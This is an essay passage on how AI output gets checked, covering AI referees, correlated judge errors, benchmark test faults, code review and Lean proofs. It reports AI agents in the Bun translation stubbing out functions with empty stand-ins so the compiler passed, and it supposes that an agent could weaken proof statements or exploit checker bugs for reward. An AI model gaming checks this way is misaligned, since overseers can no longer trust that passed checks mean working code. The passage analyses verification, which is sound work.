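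Whether a partner can trust the system as much as a junior depends on what the partner knows about each. The partner has seen the junior's earlier work, knows what the junior tends to get wrong and can ask which cases they looked at and rejected. The reader who answered the Slaw critique adds that lawyers trained in ordinary research methods find and read real cases. Past experience is a poorer guide with an AI system. As Williams notes, a tool that summarises short documents well may fail when drafting arguments from long ones, and its performance can change under the same version name. Better records of how often each tool fails at each task would help, but the partner still couldn't question the tool as they would a colleague.

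Partners can review quickly partly because they were once juniors. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, people build experience through education combined with practice, and lose it over time without enough of both. If AI systems take over the routine work juniors used to practise on, fewer people will later be able to check work quickly. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop", and suggest that practice on simulated cases could replace some of the lost experience.

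## The view that machines will do most of the checking

Under both views so far, a person does the checking. On a third view, AI reduces the effort needed to check work as well as to produce it, and may reduce the effort of checking more. A lawyer who would need hours to check a memo alone could then spend very little time on it, because a machine would do most of the checking.

In *LLM verification* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham predicts that people will publish documents with a checklist attached. Each row is a property, such as accurate facts, consistent logic, a new central idea or readable writing, and each column gives the verdict of a different AI model. Programmers already do something similar with tests, and mathematicians with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. He advises people to ask an AI system for both an answer and a way to verify it. For a tax return, this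 could be a check against each tax rule, and for an insurance decision, a comparison with the closest precedents.

### AI referees

The argument is clearest for academic peer review, in which volunteers read each paper and advise on whether to publish it. *Just Ask the Model* cites an estimate that peer review costs $1.5 billion a year in the United States, and notes that companies already sell AI referee reports to authors. Martin Monperrus argues that if AI systems write papers in minutes, journals need checking that keeps pace.

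Some people expect readers to fall back on authors' reputations, since nobody can read all the new papers. Cunningham thinks another effect works against this. In his model, a reader sees only

s = q + p

where q is the quality of the work and p is its polish. Polish used to be a fair sign of quality, because good work tended to be polished too. If AI makes every paper polished, s becomes less informative and readers rely more on reputation. But if AI also lets readers observe q cheaply, they rely on reputation less. Cunningham suspects that language models may be relatively better referees than authors, which would help people without credentials.

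He also models someone who has several ideas and can pay to find out what each is worth. In this model, extra ideas raise the expected gain more when checks cost less. If the ideas' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each check costs 0.32, having ten ideas instead of one raises the expected gain only from 0.18 to 0.20. If each check costs 0.02, it rises from 0.48 to 0.79.

Cunningham calls these models hasty, and the second assumes that a check always reveals an idea's true value. He gives no measurements of how good AI referees are. Some things readers want to know can't be checked from a paper's text alone, such as whether a medical treatment works. Authors could also game a checklist by submitting reworded versions of the same paper. If each version of a wrong paper has a 10% chance of passing and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes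 is about 65%.

### How a model checks

The simplest method is to show a model the question and the answer and ask whether the answer is correct. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, told the checking model that it was a teacher evaluating a student's answer, and had it reason step by step and finish with "correct" or "incorrect". A model used this way can rely only on the text and what it learned in training.

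Another method checks the output against a source. Software splits the output into claims, searches the source for relevant passages and prompts the model to judge whether they support each claim, as the VeriFact system does with patients' records. This automated check can go wrong if the search misses an important passage.

A model can also write code to check the output, for example by recalculating sixty notice payments from the staff records, or it can translate a proof into a language that a proof checker can read. The computer then runs the check reliably, but the model's code or translation may check the wrong thing. Finally, several models can judge the same output and vote.

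### When a second model helps

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models from seven families, which are groups of related models of different sizes. The nine tasks were sudoku, logic puzzles, multiplying 4 × 4 matrices, two sets of mathematics problems and four sets of questions on common sense, science and social science. One model answered each question, and then the same model or another judged the answer. The researchers could mark every answer right or wrong, which let them count the false passes and false alarms.

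They measured the benefit as "verifier gain". Imagine that the first model keeps answering a question until the checker accepts an answer. The gain is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If r is the share of all answers that are correct, and the checker accepts a share a of the correct answers and a share b of the wrong ones, then

gain = r × a / (r × a + (1 − r) × b) − r

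Suppose 60% of answers are correct (r) and the checker accepts 90% of the correct ones (a). If it also accepts 30% of wrong answers, 82% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 22 percentage points. If it accepts 80% of wrong answers, the gain is only 3 points. A checker's overall accuracy can be misleading. When 95% of answers are correct, a checker that accepts everything is 95% accurate but has a gain of zero.

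Models gained least from checking their own answers, a little more from checking answers by other models in the same family, and most from checking answers by models in other families. Checkers were more likely to accept a wrong solution the more it resembled what they would have written. This makes sense if the false assumption that produced a mistake also makes the mistake look right.

A second reason may be that some models already check themselves while answering, which leaves fewer errors for another check by the same model to find. Phrases like "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of the answers from the Qwen3 family and 73% of those from the DeepSeek family, but in only 1–2% of those from two older families.

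Checking also brought larger gains on Sudoku, the logic puzzles and both sets of mathematics problems, which were easier to check relative to how hard they were to solve. On the questions about science and common sense, judging an answer took much the same knowledge as giving one. Matrix multiplication was also relatively hard to check because, according to Lu and colleagues, there is no shortcut for checking a product. Freivalds' test is a shortcut, but it saves little on 4 × 4 matrices, where one round takes 48 multiplications instead of 64.

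Cunningham expects machine checking to bring the largest benefits where checking is costly, but in these experiments it helped most on tasks that allow a short check. Both can be true, since a mathematics problem may be slow for a person to check but quick for a model. The tests covered only openly available models with up to 72 billion parameters, which are well behind the best current models, and none of the tasks resembled a legal memo.

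### Checkers that can't work out the answer

Some checks require the checker to solve the problem again. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave twelve models electrical circuits and asked for the current in every branch. Eleven of them solved at most 14% of the circuits. The researchers then asked the models to judge proposed answers, letting them work through the circuits first. The same eleven accepted between 1% and 30% of the correct answers. They had recalculated the currents, made mistakes (mostly with plus and minus signs) and rejected the correct answer because it differed from their own.

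One of the models, Qwen3-14B, rejected 99% of the wrong answers but also 97% of the correct ones. The twelfth model, Gemma-4-31B, solved 82% of the circuits, but the share of correct answers it accepted fell from 88% on the simplest circuits to 35% on the most complex. Stronger models would probably manage these circuits, but they may have the same trouble with problems near the limit of their own ability.

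Circuits can be checked with less work by confirming that the current flowing into each junction equals the current flowing out. But an answer with every sign reversed also passes. Kawada and Kellis give a simpler example. The last digit of 4 × 28 + 15 must be 7, which rules out 138 but not 137, although the correct answer is 127.

A checker doesn't always have to be able to produce the answer. In a task that involved finding a particular kind of stretch in a DNA sequence, none of the twelve models solved more than 2% of the problems, but five could tell correct answers from wrong ones to some extent.

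A correct check doesn't help if the system ignores the result. In one task, models judged a proposed answer to a logic puzzle and rejected it as wrong. When the same models had to solve the puzzle and a user or tool supplied that answer, they still gave it at least 93% of the time. A developer who wants checks to matter should therefore make a failed check block the output rather than rely on the model to act on it.

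### Shared errors

The main objection to machine checking is that the checker may make the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose 10% of an AI system's claims are wrong. If the checker accepts one in ten of those wrong claims, 1% of all claims are wrong and get through. If it makes most of the same mistakes as the system and accepts six in ten, 6% of all claims are wrong and get through.

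Using a checker from another developer may help less than Lu and colleagues' results suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer tend to make similar errors, but so do more accurate models in general. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of AI judges picking the better of two responses. A correlation of 0 means the judges err independently, and 1 means they always err on the same items. Among recent models, the average was 0.42 for pairs from different developers and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models.

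Shared errors limit what voting can achieve. With n judges and an average error correlation of ρ, the judges carry about as much independent evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

judges who err independently. Hossain and colleagues' main panel had ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, and a correlation of 0.206. That makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even a million judges would be worth fewer than five, since the formula can never exceed 1/ρ.

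GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent models. Adding weaker models made the evidence more independent but did not always make the vote more accurate. On one dataset, a mixed panel of eleven models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models. On another, the mixed panel did better.

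Changing the type of checker may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a different kind of automated judge, and found that the language models also made nearly all of Jev's confident errors. Some of these may not be real errors, because the human raters who set the standard sometimes disagreed or followed unwritten conventions.

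### Checking the checker

If checkers can be wrong, somebody has to check them. One reply is that nobody needs a perfect checker, only one whose error rates are known. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to measure these. People label a sample as correct or wrong, the checker judges the same sample, and the comparison gives a and b, the shares of correct and wrong work it accepts. The share of all work that is correct is then

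r = (share accepted − b) / (a − b)

Suppose a checker accepts 840 of 1,000 claims, and the sample gives 95% for a and 20% for b. Then r is about 85%, and about 29 of the 840 accepted claims are wrong. But the calculation doesn't identify which ones, so, like spot-checking, it doesn't help a lawyer who must have no false citations.

Labelling 200 claims at five minutes each takes about 17 hours, which works out to six seconds per claim if the checker then handles 10,000. But the estimate of b, the share of wrong claims that the checker accepts, depends only on the wrong claims in the sample. If 5% of the 200 are wrong and the checker accepts two of those ten, the true value of b could plausibly be from about 3% to 56%. As the AI system improves, people must label more claims to find enough mistakes.

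*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the measured rates can be reused for a new model only if they stay the same. They may not, since Lu and colleagues found that checkers accept more wrong answers from models that resemble them. A firm that changes the model writing its memos may therefore need a new sample.

The people who label the sample make mistakes too. According to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), the comparison then measures how often the checker agrees with those people, not how often it is right. It is possible to correct for this if someone first measures the human error rates and if the people and the checker err independently. So the reply holds for large volumes of similar work, provided that competent people can label a sample reliably.

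### Three questions on which the views part

The three views differ on whether a passed automatic check shows that the work is right. Wei's forecast depends on checks whose results closely track quality. Yuvaraj would say that a pass can't relieve a lawyer of the duty to review the work. The third view is that a pass makes the work more likely to be right, but somebody has to measure how much more likely. Code and mathematics are good areas for testing what a pass shows, because a computer can run much of the check.

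A citation to the right paragraph of a court judgment may save a lawyer most of the reading needed to check a claim. But another page may limit what that paragraph means, and a lawyer who has to rule that out must read the whole judgment. Whether machine checking saves time depends on how often the machine's search misses such a passage.

It is unclear whether anyone can check choices in the way they can check facts. Cunningham's checklist includes whether the central idea is new and whether the writing is readable. The blog post *ai reviewer* (2026) separates a referee's technical checks from the judgement of a paper's likely impact. Its author finds that judging impact rarely takes referees long, and wouldn't want to hand that task to AI for now.

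*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) adjusted AI judges' scores to match workers' ratings of AI responses. The adjustment almost eliminated the average error, but giving every response the same score would have done about as well. The adjusted scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Some of that variation may come from disagreement among the workers. Where competent people disagree about what is good, there is no reliable sample for measuring a checker's error rate.

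## Code: does passing the tests show that the program is right?

Code should be the easiest kind of output to check, because a computer can do so much of the checking. A test suite catches wrong behavior in the cases somebody thought of. A type checker confirms, without running the program, that each operation gets the right kind of data, which prevents errors such as subtracting a name from a date. In a code review, another person reads the change and decides whether to accept it. Even when every test passes, a reviewer may notice that the code solves the wrong problem, repeats existing code, or will be hard to change later.

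### A function that passes its tests

Suppose all sixty employees in the notice-pay example leave on 30 June 2026, and the program contains this function:

```python
def notice_pay(weekly_pay, start, end):
    full_years = end.year - start.year
    return full_years * weekly_pay
```

The function comes with three tests. Someone who started on 1 March 2015 and earns £600 a week should get £6,600. Someone who started on 15 January 2020 and earns £500 a week should get £3,000. Someone who started on 2 February 2026 should get nothing. All three tests pass, and together they run every line of it.

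But the function only subtracts one calendar year from another. For somebody who started on 1 September 2015, it counts 11 years, although they have served only 10 full years. If start dates fall evenly across the year, the firm will overpay about thirty people by a week's pay each.

The type checker reports no error, since subtracting 2015 from 2026 gives a whole number. A reviewer could find the mistake, but only by asking what happens to people who start late in the year. The tests miss it because all three invented employees started before 30 June. More tests with start dates that early would miss it too, but one with a September start date would reveal it.

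### Tests that reject correct programs

The benchmarks that AI developers use to measure coding skill give some evidence of how good tests are. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The AI model gets a bug report and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a patch (a change to the code). The patch must pass the tests that came with the original fix and must not break any that passed before. The model never sees these tests.

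In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI found faults in at least 59.4% of 138 problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a detail of the original fix. For example, one bug report was a request for a diagram tool to show more information. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the report, so a correct patch that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things missing from the description. One original fix had repaired three bugs in the same function, but the model received a description of only one of them.

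These are all false alarms. Because the audit covered only problems that a model often failed, it provides little evidence about false passes. The 59.4% is about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark was faulty, even though three experts had screened each problem in 2024. Finding the faults took at least six engineers per problem.

OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew its support in July 2026. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the total) to be broken, and a separate review with five engineers per task judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. Most of the faults again lead to false alarms. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks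 were unsolvable, some because the tests required class names that a model could only guess.

This time OpenAI also counted tests that cover too little, which let an incomplete patch pass. The agents named this as the problem in 4.1% of all tasks, and it was the engineers' most common choice in 9.4%. The true share may be higher, because the closer reviews left out the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged. False passes are also harder to notice than false failures, because nobody has a reason to look into a patch that passes.

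A benchmark's tests at least come from people who had no part in writing the AI model's patch. When an AI agent supplies both the patch and the tests, the tests may show very little. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined accepted patches that coding agents had written to make programs faster. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the patch also passed on the old, slow code. Such tests can show that the patch broke nothing, but not that it made anything faster. When the researchers measured the speed themselves, 18 of 30 accepted patches met their standard for an improvement, and nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Running the new tests on the old code is an easy way to check whether they test the change.

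### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, has twice compared test results with human review. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged that none could go into the project without changes. One of the four had passed even though its core function was wrong. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or poor documentation.

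The staff estimated that the four patches would take an average of 26 minutes each to repair. The maintainers had needed an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks themselves, so using the agent would save about 52 minutes per task, less the time it takes to review the patch and find what needs repair. The repair times are rough guesses about four patches, made by people who don't maintain the projects.

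In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests, for problems from SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and they didn't know who or what had written each patch. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human-written patches, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%. A model with a merge rate of 34% would therefore score 50%. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge.

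Maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing patches: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code was poor, for example wordy or at odds with the project's conventions. The first two are errors that the tests should have caught. The third is a failed judgement check. Maintainers refused almost a third of the human patches that had already been accepted, which suggests that they may disagree about such judgements.

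METR had maintainers review patches that failed the tests on 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of them. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, because a patch can be wrong even if the tests that reject it are faulty, and because OpenAI had picked the problems that a model often failed.

The figure of one half probably overstates the problem today. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents couldn't revise their patches after feedback, as a human contributor would. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the faults. It also asked the maintainers how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the patch themselves. Those answers would give a checking ratio for this kind of work, but METR didn't publish them.

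### Translating Bun with a million checks

Checking code is different when a thorough set of tests already exists. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Bun's creator Jarred Sumner, describes how AI agents translated its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The AI use cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks the job would have taken three engineers a year by hand.

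Bun's tests are written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. On one operating system, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million comparisons between actual and expected results. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all platforms, without skipping or deleting any.

Before that, Rust's compiler, which includes a strict type checker, had found about 16,000 errors for the agents to fix. Two other copies of the AI model reviewed each change, seeing only the changed code, with instructions to assume it was wrong. One of them found code that compiled without errors but would have freed the same memory twice. Sumner read a lot of the code himself, but the full change added over a million lines. At 1,000 lines an hour, reading them all would have taken about a thousand hours.

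By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, things that worked in the old version but not in the new one. In one case, the translation put a necessary step inside a check that Rust removes from release versions, so a feature worked for developers testing the program but failed for users. In another, an agent left a placeholder of 64 where the original had 2,048, which lowered the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Evidently no test exceeded that limit, but some real projects did.

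The tests therefore showed that the new Bun behaved like the old one in the cases they covered, but they didn't show that either version was right. The new version fixes 128 bugs that Sumner's team could reproduce in the old one, and the tests hadn't prevented those bugs.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model that translated it, and his list contains only the regressions noticed within two months. But the new version seems to be in wide use, since the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found its file names inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The case is unusual because Sumner's team already had the tests and could use the old program as a specification for anything the tests missed. Somebody who asks an AI agent for a new feature has no existing tests for it and no old version to compare it with.

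### Human review when output doubles

Most software companies want new features from AI, and somebody has to review them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The chief measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they go into the program. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. AI use may not explain the whole increase, since the researchers' main estimate is that it multiplied each developer's output by about 1.5.

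The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| a review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

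Approvals without any comment stayed at about half of all pull requests. A reviewer who approves silently may have read every line or none.

The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they admit that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that has become harder to maintain.

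Research on open-source projects is less reassuring. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked 6,774 accepted pull requests by AI agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for pull requests by people in the same projects. The pull requests that later needed a fix looked almost the same as the others when they were accepted. If that is generally true, a company can't simply send the risky changes to people and leave the rest to machines, because it can't easily tell which changes are risky.

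The decline in human review may not be universal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined over 2,000 public code repositories, mostly from AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific AI users may account for most of it.

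None of this gives a checking ratio, because nobody timed the reviewers. AI-written changes spent longer in review at the company, while *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that open-source projects tended to merge them slightly faster than human ones. But these times include waiting, and a change can wait for days and then take five minutes to read. Human review is also becoming harder to separate from machine review. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers said they used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review.

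### Proving that a program meets its specification

Tests can only sample the possible inputs, but formal verification can cover all of them. Somebody writes the specification as a mathematical statement, and a computer checks a proof that the program satisfies it. For notice pay, the statement might be that the result equals the weekly pay times the number of anniversaries of the start date that fall on or before the leaving date. Nobody can prove this for the faulty function, because the employee who started on 1 September 2015 is a counterexample, but it can be proved for a corrected function that subtracts a year when the anniversary is still to come.

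Writing such proofs by hand is slow, so most software has none. The task suits AI systems because the computer rejects any invalid proof, and the system can then try again without anybody reading what went wrong.

The Bun translation offers some evidence of how AI agents behave under a checker like this, because Rust's compiler guarantees a few properties for most code, such as never using memory after freeing it. The agents cleared all 16,000 errors, but at one point they were replacing the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which satisfied the compiler but did nothing useful. Sumner noticed and changed their instructions. An agent told to get a proof accepted could similarly cheat by weakening the statement it has to prove. The compiler's checks are also much narrower than a proof that a program does what its users want, so the agents' success with them is weak evidence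 of how agents would do on harder proofs.

Even when a proof is valid, a person still has to check the specification. For example, an employee who starts on 1 July 2015 and works up to and including 30 June 2026 has worked eleven full years, but the eleventh anniversary falls on the following day, so the corrected function calculates pay for only ten. Depending on how the contract counts the last day, the employee may be a week's pay short, and only someone who reads the contract will notice.

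A proof saves the checker more time when the specification is much shorter than the program. A file compressor may have thousands of lines, but one line is enough to state its most important property, which is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. The notice-pay rule takes about as long to state precisely as to program, so a proof saves the checker very little time.

### What this means for the three views

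Bun is the best case so far for the view that checking takes less work than doing. In 11 days, one engineer supervised and approved what he considered three years of work, which he could do because the tests already existed. METR's results suggest that without such preparation, a quick test covers less than a maintainer's review. They also fit verifier's law, since models improved more slowly in the maintainers' judgement than on the tests. That evidence is weak, because the difference in the rate of improvement is no longer statistically significant when METR counts only the best models of their time.

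The way companies treat code doesn't fit well with the view that whoever is responsible for work must redo most of it. Almost a third of the pull requests in He's study had no human review, and the company kept going without an obvious rise in reversals. Companies can take that risk partly because they can often undo a bad change to a program, whereas a lawyer can't take back a filed brief. The view is more convincing for software mistakes that can't be undone, such as leaking customers' passwords.

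Machines have already taken over a large part of code review, as the third view predicts, but how well they do it is unclear. Bun's AI reviewers caught real bugs even though they were copies of the model that wrote the code, the pairing that helped least in the experiments by Lu and colleagues. Neither Sumner nor He and colleagues report what share of faults the AI reviewers missed, or how often they objected to correct code. A company could estimate the share its own reviewers miss by planting known faults in a sample of changes and counting how many they catch.

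## Mathematics: what is left to check once a computer has checked the proof?

As with proofs about programs, a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof if somebody writes it in a formal language. How much work this saves depends on whether an AI system supplies a final answer, a proof in ordinary prose or a formal proof.

Suppose someone asks an AI system for the sum of the first 100 odd numbers. The system could give only the answer, 10,000, which takes a second to compare with an answer key. It could also prove in prose that the first n odd numbers always add up to n². The formula holds for n = 1, and going from n to n + 1 adds the next odd number, 2n + 1, which is the difference between n² and (n + 1)². A reader has to check this argument for gaps, which takes a minute here but can take months for a research paper. If the system writes the proof in Lean, a computer can check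 it in seconds.

### Errors in answer keys

Comparing answers with an answer key is the quickest check, but the key also has to be checked. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, scores models on their final answers. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43.

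A wrong answer key can mark correct answers as wrong, and it can pass a wrong answer if a model makes the same mistake as the key's author. Even a correct key can't show that the reasoning was sound. Someone who notices that 1, 1 + 3 and 1 + 3 + 5 are all square numbers can guess that the first 100 odd numbers add up to 10,000 without proving it.

### Reading proofs in prose

Experts who mark a prose proof have to judge the reasoning as well as the result. In July 2025, an OpenAI model scored 35 of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. It gave no answer to the sixth problem, and its developers described this to Scientific American as progress against hallucination. When a model gives no answer instead of a worthless proof, markers also have less to read.

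Models showed less restraint on research problems. For First Proof, in February 2026, eleven mathematicians set ten problems they had solved but whose solutions they had not yet published. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organisers found that existing AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two passed expert review. If an expert takes three hours to read each proof and two in ten are correct, experts spend an average of 15 hours reading for each correct proof.

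Experts also made mistakes at first. OpenAI tried the same problems with an unreleased model and, after hearing from experts, thought at least six of its proofs were probably right. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that the company later lowered this to at least five, because one proof it had been confident in was wrong. None of these reports gives the experts' hours, so we can't calculate a checking ratio from them.

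*Accelerating mathematics* (2026), a blog post, describes amateurs using AI to write long documents that claim breakthroughs but that experts can reject within about five minutes. Rejecting a proof can be that quick because one fatal error is enough, whereas accepting one means reading all of it. As models improve and stop making obvious errors, their wrong proofs will probably take longer to reject.

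Someone also has to check whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found solutions in existing papers, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The mathematician Thomas Bloom's website listed the problems as "open", which only meant that he didn't know of a solution. Showing that nobody has solved a problem before is a difficult completeness check. Scientific American reports that Google's Gemini found a solution to another Erdős problem in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose author hadn't realised that it solved the problem.

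### How Lean checks a proof

Here is the result about odd numbers in Lean:

```lean
theorem sum_odd (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ k ih => rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]; ring
```

The first two lines state the theorem that, for every natural number n, adding up 2i + 1 for i from 0 to n − 1 gives n². The rest is a script that Lean follows to build the proof. It starts with n = 0, where the sum and n² are both 0. Then it assumes the result for k, adds the next odd number and calls a routine named `ring` to do the remaining algebra.

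Lean turns this script into a much longer record that spells out every step, naming the logical rule or earlier theorem used and what it applies to. A small program at the centre of Lean, called the kernel, then checks that the material supplied at each step has the form the rule requires, and that the record proves exactly the statement at the top. If any check fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

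Nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote the script, or even `ring`. If a bug made `ring` treat k² + 2k + 1 as equal to (k + 2)², `ring` couldn't supply valid steps, and the kernel would reject the result. Mistakes outside the kernel can therefore make Lean reject a correct proof but shouldn't make it accept a wrong one.

The kernel could still have a bug. Cook argues that this is very unlikely to matter, because hundreds of PhD-years of work have gone into Rocq, a similar program, and a wrong proof would have to exploit a bug nobody knows about. This argument is convincing for accidental mistakes, but less so for an AI system that makes millions of attempts and gets a reward whenever the kernel accepts one, since it might find such a bug by chance. A cautious checker can run the same record through a second kernel that other people wrote.

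Lean also lets authors write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, or assume something without proving it. These gaps are quick to find because Lean warns about `sorry`, and one command lists all the assumptions a theorem depends on.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel can't tell whether the statement is the one its author had in mind. The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Somebody might try to state it like this:

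```lean
theorem twin_primes :
    ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p, p > n → (Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)) :=
  fun n => ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)⟩
```

In words, for every n there is a number p such that, *if* p is greater than n, then p and p + 2 are both prime. The one-line proof chooses p = 0, which is never greater than n, so the "if" part is always false and the whole statement counts as true. The proof is valid but has nothing to do with twin primes. To state the twin prime conjecture, the formula needs `∧` ("and") instead of the arrow `→`.

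Someone who reads Lean can spot this in a minute, but mistakes in definitions are harder to see. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers in Lean. A statement in research mathematics may rest on dozens of definitions, some written specially for the proof, and a mistake in any of them can turn the theorem into a different or easier one. The reader therefore has to check the definitions as well as the statement, but not the proof.

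People can do part of this work in advance. Boris's *Formalization of Erdős problems* describes Formal Conjectures, an open collection of conjectures stated in Lean, which Google DeepMind started in May 2025. Mathematicians can examine these statements before any AI system tries to prove them, and the system can't choose an easier statement.

### What it took to check the Kepler conjecture

Before AI could help, writing a formal proof often took far more work than reading the original. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of packing equal balls fills more of space than the way grocers stack oranges. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) describes their proof as a long mathematical text and three major pieces of computer code. Twelve referees worked on it for about four years and reported that they were 99% certain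 it was correct, but they couldn't check all the computer calculations. The full proof wasn't published until 2006.

Hales wanted more than 99% certainty, so in January 2003 he announced a project to write a formal proof, which he expected to take about 20 person-years. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) describes the finished work. An ordinary processor could check the main statement in about five hours, not counting three parts that needed heavy computation. Anyone can repeat that check, but so much preparation for a single proof makes sense only if certainty is very valuable.

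### AI now writes the formal proofs

AI has greatly reduced this effort. In June 2026, the top AI system on Lean's public leaderboard had solved 45 hard formalisation problems. By September, the leader had solved 264, although the list of problems seems to have grown.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows how long it can take to find and check a proof. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which OpenAI published in September, gives a proof by an unreleased model that a smooth flow can break down. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether this was possible. The problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million, has four versions, and The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have proved the two in which smooth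 flow breaks down. Up to 10,000 copies of the model worked at once for 88 hours to find the proof, and writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours.

Those 17 hours are machine time, possibly spread over many copies, so they can't be compared directly with Hales's person-years. Still, they are only about a fifth of the time it took to find the proof.

But the Lean proof may not be a translation of the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the Lean check supports the result but not the argument in the 166-page paper, and anyone who wants to use a step from the paper still has to check it. Mathematicians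 told NPR that they believed the paper was correct too, but James Maynard of Oxford says in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that he finds it very difficult to get any human understanding from it.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, most of them by an unreleased model that had tried about 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to the repository. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

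OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that all three came from a group without Lean proofs. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some because of faulty proofs and one because of an outdated citation. The withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the total, which reflects only the problems people noticed within a day.

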